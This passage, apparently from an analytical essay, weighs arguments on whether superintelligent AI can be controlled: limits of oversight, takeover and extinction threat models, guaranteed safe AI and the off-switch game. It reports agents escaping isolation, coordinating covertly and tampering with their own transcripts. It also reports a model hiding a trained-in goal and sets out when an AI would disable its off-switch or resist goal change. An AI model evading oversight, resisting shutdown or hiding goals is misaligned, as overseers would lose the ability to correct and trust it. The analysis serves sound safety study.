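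These arguments apply only to a system whose goals conflict with its operators' instructions, so calling control "inherently adversarial" is too strong. Some researchers hope to build machines that are unsure of their own objectives and therefore have a reason to accept correction. But operators who cannot tell whether a system has conflicting goals would still have to prepare for it to resist. Aguirre also responds more directly, by arguing that control would fail even if alignment were perfect.

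### Approval without understanding

He holds that superintelligence would differ so much from people in speed, complexity and depth of thought that control would be "either impossible or meaningless". He illustrates this with a chief executive who experiences time at one-fiftieth of the rate of her company. As Clark (2025) describes it in *Import AI 435*, a newsletter by a co-founder of the AI company Anthropic, the staff mean well but cannot wait for an executive who is so slow and so rarely available. They develop procedures for working around her and transfer as much authority as they can to themselves.

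At fifty times the executive's speed, the company experiences a year in about a week of her time, and nearly 17 days pass for it while she sleeps for eight hours. Emergency shutdown has the same problem. If an operator takes ten minutes to notice a fault and stop the system, an AI running fifty times as fast has the equivalent of more than eight hours to act.

An AI system can also make too many decisions for people to review. Suppose the supermarket AI decides every day how much of each of 2,000 products to send to each of 500 shops, which makes a million decisions. A supervisor who reviews 100 decisions in an eight-hour day has just under five minutes for each and sees one in 10,000. The chain would need 10,000 supervisors to review everything, and twice as many if the number of decisions doubled.

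Random checks would still catch common faults. If 1 per cent of the decisions are bad, she has a 63 per cent chance of finding at least one on the first day and a 99 per cent chance within a five-day week. But if only ten decisions in the million are bad, she will find one every 1,000 days on average, by which time the system will have made about 10,000 bad decisions. Those may be tolerable if they only result in too much lettuce, but they matter a great deal if the AI is sending out contaminated baby food.

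An automated filter could pick out suspicious decisions for her. Suppose it catches nine of the ten bad ones and raises a false alarm on 1 per cent of the rest. It would then flag about 10,000 decisions a day, a hundred times as many as she can review. The false-alarm rate would have to be below about 0.01 per cent for her to keep up, and one bad decision a day would still get through. She would also have to trust the filter. Researchers have begun to measure whether weaker overseers can supervise stronger systems with such help.

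More supervisors would not help if none of them understood the decisions. If an expert would need 40 hours to follow the analysis behind an order, a supervisor with five minutes would have about one five-hundredth of the time required. She would have to rely on a summary, probably written by the AI itself, and her approval would be a formality.

*Ant Aligned Humans*, by the computer scientist Vincent Conitzer, imagines an extreme gap in understanding, in which humans do what ants want, as the ants themselves conceive of it. These humans fail to stop the spread of a disease that they could have stopped if they had spent some time learning about the world. An ant has no concept of infection, so it could not give informed approval to a quarantine. The humans would have to either let the disease spread while they waited for approval or act without it and no longer be under the ant's control.

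Yampolskiy doubts that people could escape this problem by merging with machines. He expects the human brain to drop out of any such partnership, openly or in effect, because it would be too slow and have nothing to contribute.

A better reply is that people can keep control without approving each decision. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) suggests that as automation spreads, human agency may depend more on authority over an AI's objectives, its operating boundaries and the procedures for intervening. A spending limit applies to all one million of the supermarket's decisions, however fast the AI makes them. *Limits of Safe AI Deployment* (2025) distinguishes control, which aims to prevent failures, from oversight, which often detects and remedies them afterwards. The spending limit is control, and the supervisor's spot checks are oversight. The review example therefore shows that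 case-by-case approval fails, but it does not show that limits fail.

Limits have their own weakness, because somebody has to think of them. If managers forbid any order above £10,000, an AI that is trying to be helpful might split a larger order into several smaller ones. The managers can prevent this by also capping the daily total, but they will overlook more gaps of this kind as the system comes to understand more things that they do not. Aguirre's argument is therefore stronger when it rests on this difference in understanding than on speed alone.

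The story of the slow executive also assumes that her staff, though well-meaning, would rather keep the company running at full speed than wait for her. Staff who cared most about keeping her in charge could stop and wait. A perfectly aligned AI whose users wanted to stay in charge might do the same, and it could use the time to explain its plans in terms they could follow. But they would lose most of the benefit of its speed, and a company that accepted this loss would have to compete with others that did not.

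### The pressure to delegate

Aguirre's remaining argument is that races between developers, economic pressure to delegate and the possibility that AI systems will spread on their own undermine any serious attempt at control. In an earlier essay, *Keep the Future Human* (2025), he writes that companies hope to capture a large share of the world's $100 trillion of annual economic output by automating human labour, and that governments fear a rival will gain a decisive military advantage. A supermarket that waits for human approval before restocking will have emptier shelves than one that does not. Each manager who removes an approval step may be making a sensible decision, even if nobody is eventually in charge.

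He also expects AGI to lead quickly to superintelligence, because even a modestly superhuman system would have several ways to improve itself. In that case, people might build superintelligence before they learned to control it, even if control were possible in principle.

Competition can explain why people would give up control, but it does not prove that they must. If the law imposed the same limits on every supermarket, none would lose customers to a rival by following them. Aguirre accepts a version of this point. He writes that developers might be able to reach controlled superintelligence by building formally verified systems with extreme care and expanding them gradually, although this would require a near-complete reversal of current priorities and practices. His claim is therefore closer to a forecast of where AI development is heading than to a proof that control is impossible.

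### How institutions direct experts

People already direct others who know far more than they do. Patients give instructions to surgeons, and civilian ministers give orders to generals. A company's board might vote on a few dozen matters a year while its staff make millions of decisions. In each case, the people in charge set aims, ask for second opinions and remove experts who abuse their trust, without following every step of the experts' reasoning.

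*Superintelligence Strategy* (2025) would extend this arrangement to AI. It proposes giving AI systems duties like a professional adviser's, including loyalty, openness about their actions and informed consent for important decisions. It acknowledges that automation reduces direct control over specific decisions, but aims to keep people in control of the pivotal ones. An article in the newsletter Understanding AI predicts a similar division in war. AI would take over tactical decisions, much as Waymo's driverless cars already make second-by-second driving decisions, while generals would go on choosing what kinds of target to attack.

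One reader objected that the article assumes a limit to AI's intelligence, and asked whether AI would eventually beat the generals too. It might, but better judgement does not automatically bring authority. Generals are usually better strategists than the ministers who command them, yet in many countries they obey anyway. The objection holds only if people choose to defer to the better strategist or the better strategist can take power.

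*Precedents for the Unprecedented* argues that a large enough strategic advantage can make formal checks and balances irrelevant in practice, and that a system better than people at planning, persuasion and coordination could take control of the institutions meant to restrain it. Human experts rarely have an advantage that large. A surgeon thinks at about the same speed as her patient and cannot copy herself. Other surgeons can check her work, and she may lose her licence or go to prison if she abuses her position. A general who wants to seize power needs thousands of soldiers to follow him. Each of these restraints would be weaker for an AI that could run many fast copies of itself.

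Aguirre's own answer depends on how capable the AI is. In *Engineering the future*, a chapter of *Keep the Future Human*, he writes that decent institutions using AI tools can probably manage systems comparable to the most advanced ones then available. He argues elsewhere in the essay that superintelligence could run hundreds of times faster than people and form groups larger and more effective than any human organisation, so it could supplant whole companies and nations. An institution can direct an expert partly because it is more powerful than any one person, and it would lose that advantage over a system that outperformed whole institutions. This is a good reason to doubt that existing institutions could restrain superintelligence, but it does not show that they would fail to restrain an AI only somewhat better than the best human experts.

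### Tools, guarantees and a prohibition

*Control Inversion* recommends no policies. In *Keep the Future Human*, Aguirre wants governments to close the "gates" to AI that combines high autonomy, high generality and high intelligence, and to encourage what he calls Tool AI instead. A tool may be very good at one thing, like AlphaGo, the program that beat the world's best Go players. He would allow systems that combine two of the three properties, but he thinks managing them would take major effort.

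Aguirre argues that Tool AI must remain under "meaningful and guaranteed" human control. People should be closely involved in what the system does and make the key decisions, and guarantees should limit whatever it does on its own. He defines a guarantee as a numerical probability for some event, together with a reason to believe that number. He calls zero failures the ideal and hopes to come close to it. By this standard he is asking for sufficient rather than full control, and he disagrees with defenders of sufficient control mainly about whether anyone could achieve it for superintelligence.

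Such a number must account for how often the system acts. If one in every billion of the supermarket AI's decisions causes a disaster, and it makes a million decisions a day, it will cause a disaster about every 1,000 days. Even this failure rate would be hard to establish by testing. To show with 95 per cent confidence that the rate was no higher, the chain would need about three billion decisions without a disaster, which would take more than eight years. This is partly why formal proof is attractive. Aguirre hopes developers will prove properties such as a human's ability to shut the system down. Such proofs are now possible only for fairly short programs and simple properties, but he thinks AI could help extend them to much more complex software.

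His main proposals for closing the gates concern computing power. Governments would require companies to report how much they use and set hard caps on both training and running AI. The cap on running AI bears directly on the problem of the slow executive because it limits how fast a system can operate. He expects enforcement to be feasible because only a handful of companies make the specialised chips. Developers of systems that combined all three properties would also be strictly liable for any harm, so they would have to pay even if they had taken reasonable care.

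Aguirre concedes that people would wait longer for some benefits, including cures for diseases. He argues that waiting is still better because almost everyone could enjoy those benefits later, while rushing could end in catastrophe. This argument is more persuasive for a short delay than for a long one. About 60 million people die every year, so a large share of those alive today would miss the benefits if the delay lasted several decades. The delay would be permanent if no design for superintelligence ever proved controllable.

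The Future of Life Institute published a shorter demand, the Statement on Superintelligence, on 22 October 2025. It calls for a ban on developing superintelligence, to be lifted only if there is strong public support and a "broad scientific consensus" that the work will be done safely and the result kept under control. The institute reported more than 15,000 signatures that day, and the total reached the tens of thousands by the end of the year. The signatories include Steve Bannon, a former adviser to Donald Trump, and Susan Rice, who was Barack Obama's national security adviser.

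The Statement does not specify how broad the consensus must be or who would decide whether the public had agreed. Scientists could in principle meet the first condition without a proof of safety, by agreeing that the remaining risk was low enough. The Statement requires control as well as safety, which would rule out a benevolent superintelligence that nobody could overrule.

Another critic of the race to superintelligence, the nonprofit research group AI Futures Project, instead wants to delay the technology until 2040, according to Axios' *First look* (2026). The group thinks that people can slow its development but not prevent it, and that they should use the extra time to prepare. The Statement's prohibition would continue after 2040 if scientists still did not agree that anyone could control superintelligence.

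## How the impossibility claim differs from the prediction of extinction

Aguirre expects people to lose power to any superintelligence they build, and the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) expects them to die. Neither forecast follows from the argument that nobody can guarantee control. The debate often conflates four claims: that nobody can guarantee control, that people will probably lose it, that they would never regain it, and that the loss would kill nearly everyone. Each claim after the first needs an additional argument.

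| Claim | What has to be true for it to hold |
|---|---|
| Nobody can guarantee control | Some possible failure escapes every proof and precaution |
| People will probably lose control | Someone builds the system, and the chance of failure over the period in question is above one half |
| The loss would be permanent | The AI can stop people from regaining control, and keeps that ability |
| The loss would kill nearly everyone | The AI has a reason to kill people, or its plans would kill them as a side effect, and it has the means |

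An airline cannot guarantee that its next flight will land safely, even though the flight almost certainly will. A loss of control can also be temporary, as it was in the July break-in at Hugging Face. OpenAI had given roughly 1,200 agents cyber-security tests to complete in isolation from one another. Chan, Winter and colleagues (2026), in *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?*, recount that the agents coordinated through a makeshift message board, got onto the internet without permission and tried to tamper with the transcripts of their own actions. OpenAI still regained control. Chan and colleagues warn that more capable systems might keep running outside their operators' computers, in persistent networks that are hard to contain. This could make a loss of control permanent.

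A permanent loss of control need not cause deaths either, and Stix and colleagues rate persistence and severity separately. The gorillas in Russell's comparison lost control of their future long ago, but some still live in the wild. People could also use an AI-designed weapon to kill nearly everyone without any loss of control, if every AI system involved followed its instructions.

The chance of dying through loss of control is the product of three probabilities: that people lose control, that the loss is permanent if it happens, and that a permanent loss kills nearly everyone. If each is 80 per cent, the product is 51 per cent. For the product to exceed 90 per cent, three equal probabilities would each have to be nearly 97 per cent. People who expect extinction can reply, as MIRI does, that if an AI is far more capable than people and has goals they did not choose, the same two facts may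 make all three steps likely.

### The case for extinction

Yudkowsky, who co-founded MIRI, and Nate Soares, its president, put their prediction in the title of their 2025 book, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. They predict this outcome if developers build superhuman AI with present methods, a condition that International Business Times Australia's *Five Leading AI Experts Warn Superintelligence Could Kill Humans* includes in its summary. MIRI's *The Problem* (2024) makes much the same case but was written independently of the book.

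MIRI first argues that AI will not stop at human level. Within a year, programs that play the board game Go went from never winning a match against the worst professionals to never losing one against the best. Transistors can switch at least ten million times faster than neurons can fire, and developers can add computing power more easily than evolution could enlarge the human brain.

MIRI also says that a superintelligence would pursue goals, meaning only that it would keep steering events towards a particular result, whether or not it had anything like human desires. The chess program Stockfish does this when it changes its plan after each of its opponent's moves but keeps working towards checkmate. MIRI thinks any system able to complete long and difficult projects must behave similarly. If such a system had the goal of moving a ball up a hill, a person in its path would be an obstacle,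 just as a wall would. Like the supermarket AI, it would have a reason to avoid being switched off, and would resist any change to its goal for the same reason.

MIRI expects the goals to be wrong because developers "grow" AI systems through training rather than designing their inner workings. Training selects for behaviour, and developers have no reliable way to check which goals lie behind it. Similarly, evolution selected humans for passing on their genes but produced humans who like sugar and fat. Those tastes were a good guide to nutrition until people invented junk food. An AI might likewise acquire goals that match its developers' wishes during training but diverge from them once it has more options. Developers normally correct such faults by trial and error. With superintelligence, MIRI argues, they would have to solve many of the problems on the "first critical try", because a failure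 could leave them unable to try again.

A superintelligence with the wrong goals would compete with people for power and resources. MIRI expects people to lose, and Yudkowsky has argued that such an AI would not spare them even the sunlight they need to live. MIRI's research leadership puts the probability of extinction at "upward of 90%" if governments do not respond aggressively in the near term.

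The prediction of extinction does not require control to be impossible. MIRI expects that AI could in principle be built without these defects, though it regards this as a long-term hope. Yampolskiy quotes an earlier passage in which Yudkowsky objects to calling friendly AI theoretically impossible, because that is a claim about every possible mind and a single counterexample would refute it. Yudkowsky thought it more likely that the problem was solvable but that nobody would get around to solving it in time.

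A flaw in the argument from undecidability would therefore not affect MIRI's forecast. The two positions also lead to different policies. If no one could ever control a superintelligence, people who insisted on control would have to ban the technology permanently. On Yudkowsky's view, a ban could end once researchers had solved the problem.

### How wrong the goals would have to be

Katja Grace, who founded the research group AI Impacts, looks for gaps in arguments like MIRI's in *Counterarguments to the basic AI x-risk case* (2022). She accepts that developers may never align an AI perfectly but argues that this is not enough to predict catastrophe. People's values differ too, and a future shaped by somebody else's values is not usually a catastrophe. The prediction depends on how close an AI's goals have to be to human ones, which nobody knows.

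Yudkowsky argued that human values are fragile. If a description of what people want left out their dislike of boredom, an AI following it might fill the future with repetitions of one perfect moment. Grace compares this to a child drawing a face from memory and forgetting the nose, a mistake that image generators trained on many photographs rarely make. She suggests that AI trained on examples of human values might likewise learn them closely, with small errors that do little harm.

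MIRI would answer that an AI can learn what people value without pursuing it. It could give every answer its developers wanted on an ethics test and still have other goals. Grace also allows for this. A system that understood its situation and pretended to share its trainers' aims might want almost anything, so her reassurance about small errors would not apply to it. Much therefore depends on whether training produces systems whose values are slightly wrong or systems that only pretend to share their trainers' aims. MIRI cites an experiment from January 2024 in which Anthropic's researchers gave a model secret instructions during training. The model kept them secret under evaluation and reasoned, incompetently, about when to lie. This is evidence that a model can hide a goal, but much weaker evidence that ordinary training would create a hidden goal, because the researchers supplied the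 instructions.

Grace also questions how single-mindedly an AI would pursue its goals. A thermostat keeps a room at 68 degrees Fahrenheit, and a cleverer one might open and close the windows. A system that would do anything to maintain that temperature might buy research, influence the surrounding culture and build a mining empire. Grace thinks businesses would often prefer something in between, because a machine that will do anything to reach its goal creates expensive surprises for its owner too.

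She wrote before AI agents were common, and one of her hopeful scenarios had most customers wanting systems that simply turn an input into an output. That scenario now looks unlikely, since Chan and colleagues report that staff at leading AI companies delegate core research tasks to teams of AI systems. But an agent that works on a task for several hours is still very different from one that would seize a country's resources to finish it. The demand for agents makes MIRI's premise about goals more plausible, but it doesn't show how far those agents would go to achieve their goals.

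### Losing power without dying

The philosopher Adam Bales examines the step after that. Bales (2024), in *AI takeover and human disempowerment*, assumes for the sake of argument that AI systems will seek and gain substantial power and will not care about human flourishing. He then asks what would happen to people, and distinguishes three ways in which they might lose power:

| Form of disempowerment | What people lose | What it might look like |
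|---|---|---|
| Domination | Freedom from illegitimate power over them | AI systems force people to work |
| Incapacitation | The ability to build a good life | People cannot get food or shelter, or form friendships |
| Disenfranchisement | Influence over the course of civilisation | AI systems make the decisions that shape society, and no human process affects them |

People could be disenfranchised without being incapacitated or killed. They might still eat well, work as they pleased and raise families in a civilisation whose direction they could no longer influence.

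Bales also argues that AI could gain power without taking it from people. A researcher who cures cancer, for example, may become rich and influential, while her patients gain years of life in which to pursue their own plans. Everyone's power to do things can grow at once, but power over other people can't, because one party can have it only if another is subject to it. The usual argument that AI systems will seek power is about power to do things, so it doesn't by itself show that humans would lose out.

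One reason an AI might try to control people is to use their labour or stop them from interfering with it. Bales points out that this applies only within a limited range of capability. A weak AI could not dominate people, and a sufficiently advanced one would gain little by doing so, because it could do any job better than they could and would have little to fear from them. Even an AI between these extremes might do better by trading than by using force, because people under attack would fight back with whatever AI systems they still controlled.

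The scope of an AI's goals also matters. A system that advises on one share purchase within the next minute has no use for the whole of civilisation, but a system whose goal is to make as much money as possible, with no limit on time or method, might. Bales regards it as an open empirical question whether AI systems will develop goals this broad, and he guesses that they will not seek power insatiably.

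Bales's argument about the limited range is reassuring about domination but much less so about extinction. An AI that neither needed nor feared people would have no practical reason to keep them alive, and Bales notes that it might change the world dramatically. He treats extinction as a separate subject but observes that disenfranchisement would make it more likely, since people who want humanity to continue currently make many decisions. He concludes that the most radical kinds of disempowerment would require AI systems to become extremely powerful, and calls the case for expecting this speculative.

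### Why Yampolskiy is nearly certain

Yampolskiy's claim that nobody can fully control a superintelligence could be true even if the superintelligence treated everyone well. A car that takes its passenger to a gym without asking is outside his control but does him no harm. Yet in interviews in 2024, Yampolskiy put the probability of doom above 99 per cent. He compared permanent safety to a perpetual-motion machine. Developers might keep several generations of AI safe, he said, but the systems would keep improving, and people would get no second chance with a superintelligence.

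His 2020 preprint contains the premises for this. The system he has in mind keeps redesigning itself, so it has no final version to make safe. He reports general agreement that restraints such as sealed environments and off-switches are temporary measures at best. He also thinks people may get several attempts at the easier control problems but only one at the hardest. He reproduces a definition of the control problem that requires control over every advanced AI in the world, because a single escape might be enough.

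If these premises are right, control will fail at some point. They do not establish how an uncontrolled superintelligence would treat people, so anyone who is near-certain of doom must also assume that it would almost certainly treat them badly. Doom need not mean death. Yampolskiy objects to treating extinction as the worst possible outcome, because a future full of suffering could be worse.

### How yearly risks add up

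The premise that AI never stops improving matters because any constant yearly risk eventually makes failure certain. The table compares two constant risks with one that falls and one that rises.

| Yearly risk of failure | Chance of failure within 10 years | Within 100 years | With no time limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 per cent every year | 1.0 per cent | 9.5 per cent | Certain |
| 1 per cent every year | 9.6 per cent | 63 per cent | Certain |
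| 1 per cent at first, halving every year | 2.0 per cent | 2.0 per cent | 2.0 per cent |
| 0.1 per cent at first, doubling every year | 72 per cent | Certain | Certain |

Whether the risk rises or falls matters more than where it starts. The risk that doubles starts at a tenth of the one that halves, and it causes failure in only about 3 per cent of cases in the first five years. Most of the danger comes in the next five. If capability were growing faster than control, a good record in the early years of AI would therefore be poor evidence about later years.

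Control has some chance of lasting forever only if the yearly risks add up to a finite total. The halving risk has a finite total. But if the risk is 1 per cent in year one, half of 1 per cent in year two, a third of 1 per cent in year three and so on, the total grows without limit and control is certain to fail eventually. Even then, the chance of failure within a century is only about 5 per cent, and it takes about 10³⁰ years to reach 50 per cent. So an argument that control must eventually fail may tell us very little about the next thousand years.

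The risk also depends on the number of developers. If ten companies each ran an independent risk of 0.1 per cent a year, the chance that at least one would lose control within a century would be 63 per cent, about the same as for a single company with a yearly risk of 1 per cent. The risk of permanent loss is lower if people can recover from some failures. Suppose that some AI escapes control in one year out of ten, but people fail to regain control after only one escape in a hundred. The yearly risk of permanent loss is then 0.1 per cent, or 9.5 per cent over a century. That risk could be lower still if people learned from the escapes they survived.

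Yampolskiy's argument depends on the risk of losing control never falling far enough to stop accumulating, because each improvement in the AI creates new ways for control to fail. MIRI's argument does not depend on accumulation. It places most of the danger at the first attempt to build superintelligence, so preventing that attempt would avoid most of the risk, and a lucky success might too. Defenders of sufficient control need the risk to fall, perhaps because each generation of reliable AI helps people check the next. No one has measured which pattern holds for systems more capable than people, since none has existed long enough to produce a record.

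Stating the risk per year may also mislead, because the pace of AI progress could change. Chan and colleagues examine whether AI systems that do AI research could set off an "intelligence explosion", in which years of progress take months or less. They calculate from historical estimates that, once AI had fully automated this research, the pace of progress could rise tenfold in about a year and a half if no other bottleneck appeared. If the risk were 1 per cent for each year's worth of progress at today's pace, it would be almost 10 per cent per calendar year at ten times that pace. Chan and colleagues add that AI could also speed up safety research, which might offset some of this increase. But they expect protective measures that depend on slow physical work, such as manufacturing and distributing a vaccine, to lag behind.

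### What the published estimates measure

People's estimates of the danger often sound comparable when they concern different events. In 2023 Christiano gave separate estimates for two of these events. He put the probability of an AI takeover at 22 per cent, with 15 per cent from systems that humans build and 7 per cent from later systems that those AIs build. He put the probability that most people would die because of a takeover at 11 per cent. On those figures, about half of takeovers would leave most people alive. He thought that AI systems might spare humans if they cared about them even slightly.

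He put a further 9 per cent chance on most people dying for other reasons, such as a more destructive war, during the upheaval that powerful AI might bring. He put a 46 per cent chance on humanity irreversibly damaging its future in any of these ways or in others, such as a permanent dystopia. He warned that the numbers were rough guesses that changed from day to day.

In 2026, Christiano said that takeover is about as likely as not if developers build AI as fast and as easily as they can. This does not show a rise from his earlier estimate of 22 per cent, because in 2023 he had already put the chance at about 50 per cent for a world that made no effort to avoid takeover. His view of the timing is more alarming. According to *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher's human extinction warning* (Chivers, 2026), he now sees a "meaningful risk" of catastrophic and irreversible loss of control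 in the very near term.

Other estimates came after Jacob Coxon, a researcher at Anthropic, resigned in September 2026. CBS News' *Humans are "close to being outsmarted" by superintelligence, AI expert says* reported estimates from Evan Hubinger, a lead researcher at Anthropic, and Max Tegmark, a professor at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology. Geoffrey Hinton, who won a Nobel prize for his work on neural networks, gave the BBC his estimate that week.

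| Whose estimate | Event | Period or condition | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| MIRI's research leadership | Human extinction | No aggressive policy response in the near term | Above 90 per cent |
| Tegmark, in CBS News | People lose control | A completely unfettered race to build billions of superintelligent robots; the next few decades | "Way above 50%" |
| Christiano, 2023 | AI takeover | Allowing for efforts to prevent it | 22 per cent |
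| Christiano, 2023 | Most people die because of a takeover | Within ten years of powerful AI | 11 per cent |
| Hubinger, in CBS News | AI kills all humans | The next decade | Above 10 per cent |
| Hinton, in International Business Times Australia | AI kills all humans | Within a decade | 10 per cent is "not an unreasonable estimate" |

Tegmark and Hubinger could both be right. If people had a 60 per cent chance of losing control, and one such loss in six killed everyone, the chance of extinction from loss of control would be 10 per cent. Hubinger's figure works out to slightly more than 1 per cent a year, but extending that rate to a century would be a mistake if most of the danger falls in the years when superintelligence first appears.

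Nobody derived these numbers from a record of past cases, and Hinton said in the same interview that nobody knows how to estimate the risk. The figures still show where people disagree. MIRI's leaders and Christiano both take the possibility of a takeover seriously, but MIRI's leaders expect one to end in human death, while Christiano in 2023 thought that outcome about as likely as not if a takeover happened.

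Chan and colleagues, a group of 22 that includes Hinton, Bengio and researchers at OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft, give no probability of extinction. They write that loss of control could lead to a range of catastrophes, including "at the extreme, the marginalization or extinction of humanity". They also give several reasons why the worst might not happen. AI could become superhuman in a few fields, such as mathematics, long before it became superhuman in general, which would give society more time to respond. Even generally superhuman systems might not speed up technology much, because experiments and supply chains would still take time. Chan and colleagues base their call for urgent action on the size of the stakes. They want governments to require AI companies to report how they oversee their internal systems and what incidents those systems cause. Such reports could show how often people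 lose control and how quickly they regain it, but would show much less about whether a superintelligence that permanently escaped human control would let people live.

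## The case that sufficient control can be engineered

People who think engineers can control advanced AI well enough start from the fact that developers choose what they build. The undecidability theorems do not rule this out, because a developer needs only one design that works and good evidence about that design. Similarly, structural engineers have no method for judging every possible structure, but they don't need one because they build the kinds of bridge they know how to analyse. Defenders of sufficient control disagree about which kind of AI developers could understand that well, and about how much of the work of control people should leave to institutions.

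### Guaranteed safe AI

*Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse et al., 2024) proposes that AI systems come with a quantitative safety guarantee. Its 17 authors include Russell, Tegmark and the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio. They point out that about a quarter of the bridges built in the 1870s collapsed within a decade. Once engineers had a better theory of structures, the failure rate fell below 0.4 per cent per decade.

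They doubt that testing alone could achieve this for AI. Testers can find faults but cannot show that none remain. OpenAI spent months evaluating ChatGPT, and users bypassed its safeguards within a day of its release. Conditions also change after a test. For example, human drivers who get used to self-driving cars may start to drive more aggressively around them.

A guaranteed safe system has three components, shown here for an AI that orders chilled food for a supermarket chain:

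| Component | What it does | Example |
|---|---|---|
| World model | Describes mathematically how the AI's actions affect the world | How fast food warms up in a van, how long it keeps and how often vans break down |
| Safety specification | Defines which effects are acceptable | The chance that spoiled food makes any customer ill must stay below one in a million a year |
| Verifier | Produces a guarantee, in a form others can check, that the AI meets the specification if the world model is right | A calculation covering every order the AI could place |

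The guarantee can be a proof, but Dalrymple and colleagues also accept a reliable upper bound on the probability of breaking the specification, or an estimate of such a bound that improves with more computing power. This is sufficient control in the terms used here. They want society to decide how much risk the specification allows, ideally through collective deliberation. The world model has to cover every effect that matters to the specification and, where feasible, overstate the danger where there is uncertainty.

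Tegmark and the computer scientist Steve Omohundro had made a stricter proposal in *Provably Safe Systems* (2023). They proposed that powerful AI write both the software and a proof that it is safe. Finding a proof can be extremely hard, but checking one is routine, just as nobody can find the prime factors of a typical 600-digit number with an ordinary computer, but anyone can check a proposed answer by multiplying. Even a superintelligence can't produce a valid proof of a false statement in a sound logical system, so people could use its software without trusting it. They would need to understand only the statement it had proved and the small program that checked the proof. This is a good answer to Aguirre's worry about managers who approve what they can't follow. Tegmark and Omohundro would also build hardware that won't run software without the right proof, making it harder to strip the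 safeguards from a verified AI and distribute the rest.

### When the world model is wrong

Andrew Dickson objected in a 2024 essay, *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety*, that a proof is about symbols, while the danger is in the physical world. Applying a proof to the world requires an accurate model of it and accurate measurements of its starting state. People more or less have both for a computer chip but have neither for a human body or a national economy, so nobody could prove that a new molecule will harm no one.

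Simple arithmetic shows how much this matters. The probability of harm can be no greater than the probability of harm if the model is right, plus the probability that the model is wrong:

P(harm) ≤ P(harm | model right) + P(model wrong)

Suppose the verifier shows that, if the model is right, the chilled-food AI has less than a one-in-a-million chance of making anyone ill, but there is a 1 per cent chance that the model leaves out something important, such as drivers who turn off the refrigeration to save fuel. The chain can then claim only that the risk is below about 1 per cent, and that figure would barely change if the verifier proved a limit a thousand times lower.

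Defenders can reply that the figure is still useful, because it shows engineers that the model now needs more work than the proof. They could put a thermometer in each van and throw away any load that got too warm, so that the safety of the food no longer depended on an assumption about drivers. Aircraft designers also reason from imperfect models, and passengers accept the risk that remains. Dickson's objection defeats any claim to certainty about the physical world, but Dalrymple and colleagues' argument doesn't depend on such a claim.

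Somebody does have to justify the 1 per cent, and this gets harder as the AI gets more capable, because a powerful system may find actions that nobody thought to model. Dalrymple and colleagues say that developers should assume such systems will create unprecedented situations. They also concede that "harm" and "causation" are hard to define formally, so the approach is most convincing for narrow properties.

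### The off-switch game

A developer could also try to give an AI a reason to accept correction. *The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) models this as a game between a robot and a human. The robot can take an action at once, switch itself off, or defer to the human by announcing the action and waiting to see whether she switches it off. Its only aim is to get the human what she wants, but it isn't sure what that is. *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the Off-Switch Game* (2017) treats this uncertainty as an opening move by "Nature", which picks the value of the action at random. The human knows the value that was picked, while the robot knows only how likely each value was.

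Suppose the action is worth +10 to the human with probability *p* and −10 otherwise, and switching off is worth 0. Also suppose that the human makes the wrong decision with probability *e*, whether the action is good or bad.

| Robot's choice | Expected value | If *p* = 0.8 and *e* = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|
| Act at once | 10*p* − 10(1 − *p*) = 20*p* − 10 | 6 |
| Switch itself off | 0 | 0 |
| Defer | 10*p*(1 − *e*) − 10(1 − *p*)*e* = 10(*p* − *e*) | 7 |

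Deferring beats acting when 10(*p* − *e*) is greater than 20*p* − 10, which simplifies to *e* < 1 − *p*. At *p* = 0.8, the robot gains by deferring only if the human errs less than 20 per cent of the time. If she errs 30 per cent of the time, deferring is worth 5, and the robot does better to disable the switch and act. (When *p* is below one half, the robot's best alternative is to switch itself off, and it gains by deferring if *e* is less than *p*.)

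A robot is never worse off deferring to a human who never errs, because she stops its action only if the action is bad. Her decision is valuable because it gives the robot information about whether the action is good. The robot has no such reason to leave itself exposed to a lightning strike, which is as likely to stop a good action as a bad one.

The value of that information shrinks as the robot becomes more confident:

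| Robot's confidence that the action is good | Value of acting at once | Value of deferring to a human who never errs | Error rate at which deferring stops paying |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 per cent | 0 | 5 | 50 per cent |
| 60 per cent | 2 | 6 | 40 per cent |
| 80 per cent | 6 | 8 | 20 per cent |
| 95 per cent | 9 | 9.5 | 5 per cent |
| 99 per cent | 9.8 | 9.9 | 1 per cent |

A robot that is certain what a human wants will defer to her only if she is perfectly rational. Sometimes it is right not to defer. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues give the example of a self-driving car taking a toddler to preschool, which should not let the child switch it off. But a superintelligence might know its users' wishes very well and also find their judgement poor by its own standards. It would then have the same reason not to defer to any adult.

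A robot has more reason to defer to a human when a mistake would do great harm. If a good outcome is worth 10 and a bad one −1,000, a robot that is 99.9 per cent sure of its action will still defer to a human who errs up to about 9 per cent of the time. If the bad outcome were only −10, that limit would be 0.1 per cent. So developers might keep a confident AI deferential by making it take small chances of disaster seriously. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues also assume that people make fewer mistakes when more is at stake. In their formula, a human who errs 12 per cent of the time over 10 points would err about once in 22,000 decisions over 50 points. That assumption seems reasonable for everyday choices but may be wrong for a superintelligence's plans, since the plans with the highest stakes could also be the hardest to judge.

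*The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game* (2025) reaches a similar conclusion in a setting where the human sends the robot a signal about her preferences. If she is not fully rational, the robot will leave the switch alone only if it is uncertain what she wants. Uncertainty alone is not sufficient, as the 30 per cent example shows. The practical advice is to avoid machine-learning models that ignore their own uncertainty.

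### Whether the robot would really defer

The philosopher Sven Neth gives two reasons for doubt in *Off-Switching Not Guaranteed*. First, an AI might not value information. The mathematics relies on the fact that free information never makes an agent worse off in expectation, provided the agent maximises expected utility and revises its beliefs by the rules of probability. An AI that makes decisions differently, perhaps by giving extra weight to the worst outcomes, might prefer not to find out what the human thinks. Second, an AI that does value information might not be sure that the human's response will reveal her real preferences, because she could be confused or someone could be threatening her.

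Neth's second point is more troubling than it looks, because *p* and *e* are the robot's own estimates. A robot that wrongly believes it is 99 per cent likely to be right will bypass a supervisor it expects to err 2 per cent of the time, even if the action is terrible. Deference therefore depends on the robot being well calibrated, meaning it is right about 80 per cent of the time when it is 80 per cent confident.

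The game also assumes that the robot is already trying to serve the human, but people want an off switch mainly in case it isn't. If the supermarket AI's only goal is full shelves, the manager's opinion gives it no useful information, and the argument for deferring no longer applies.

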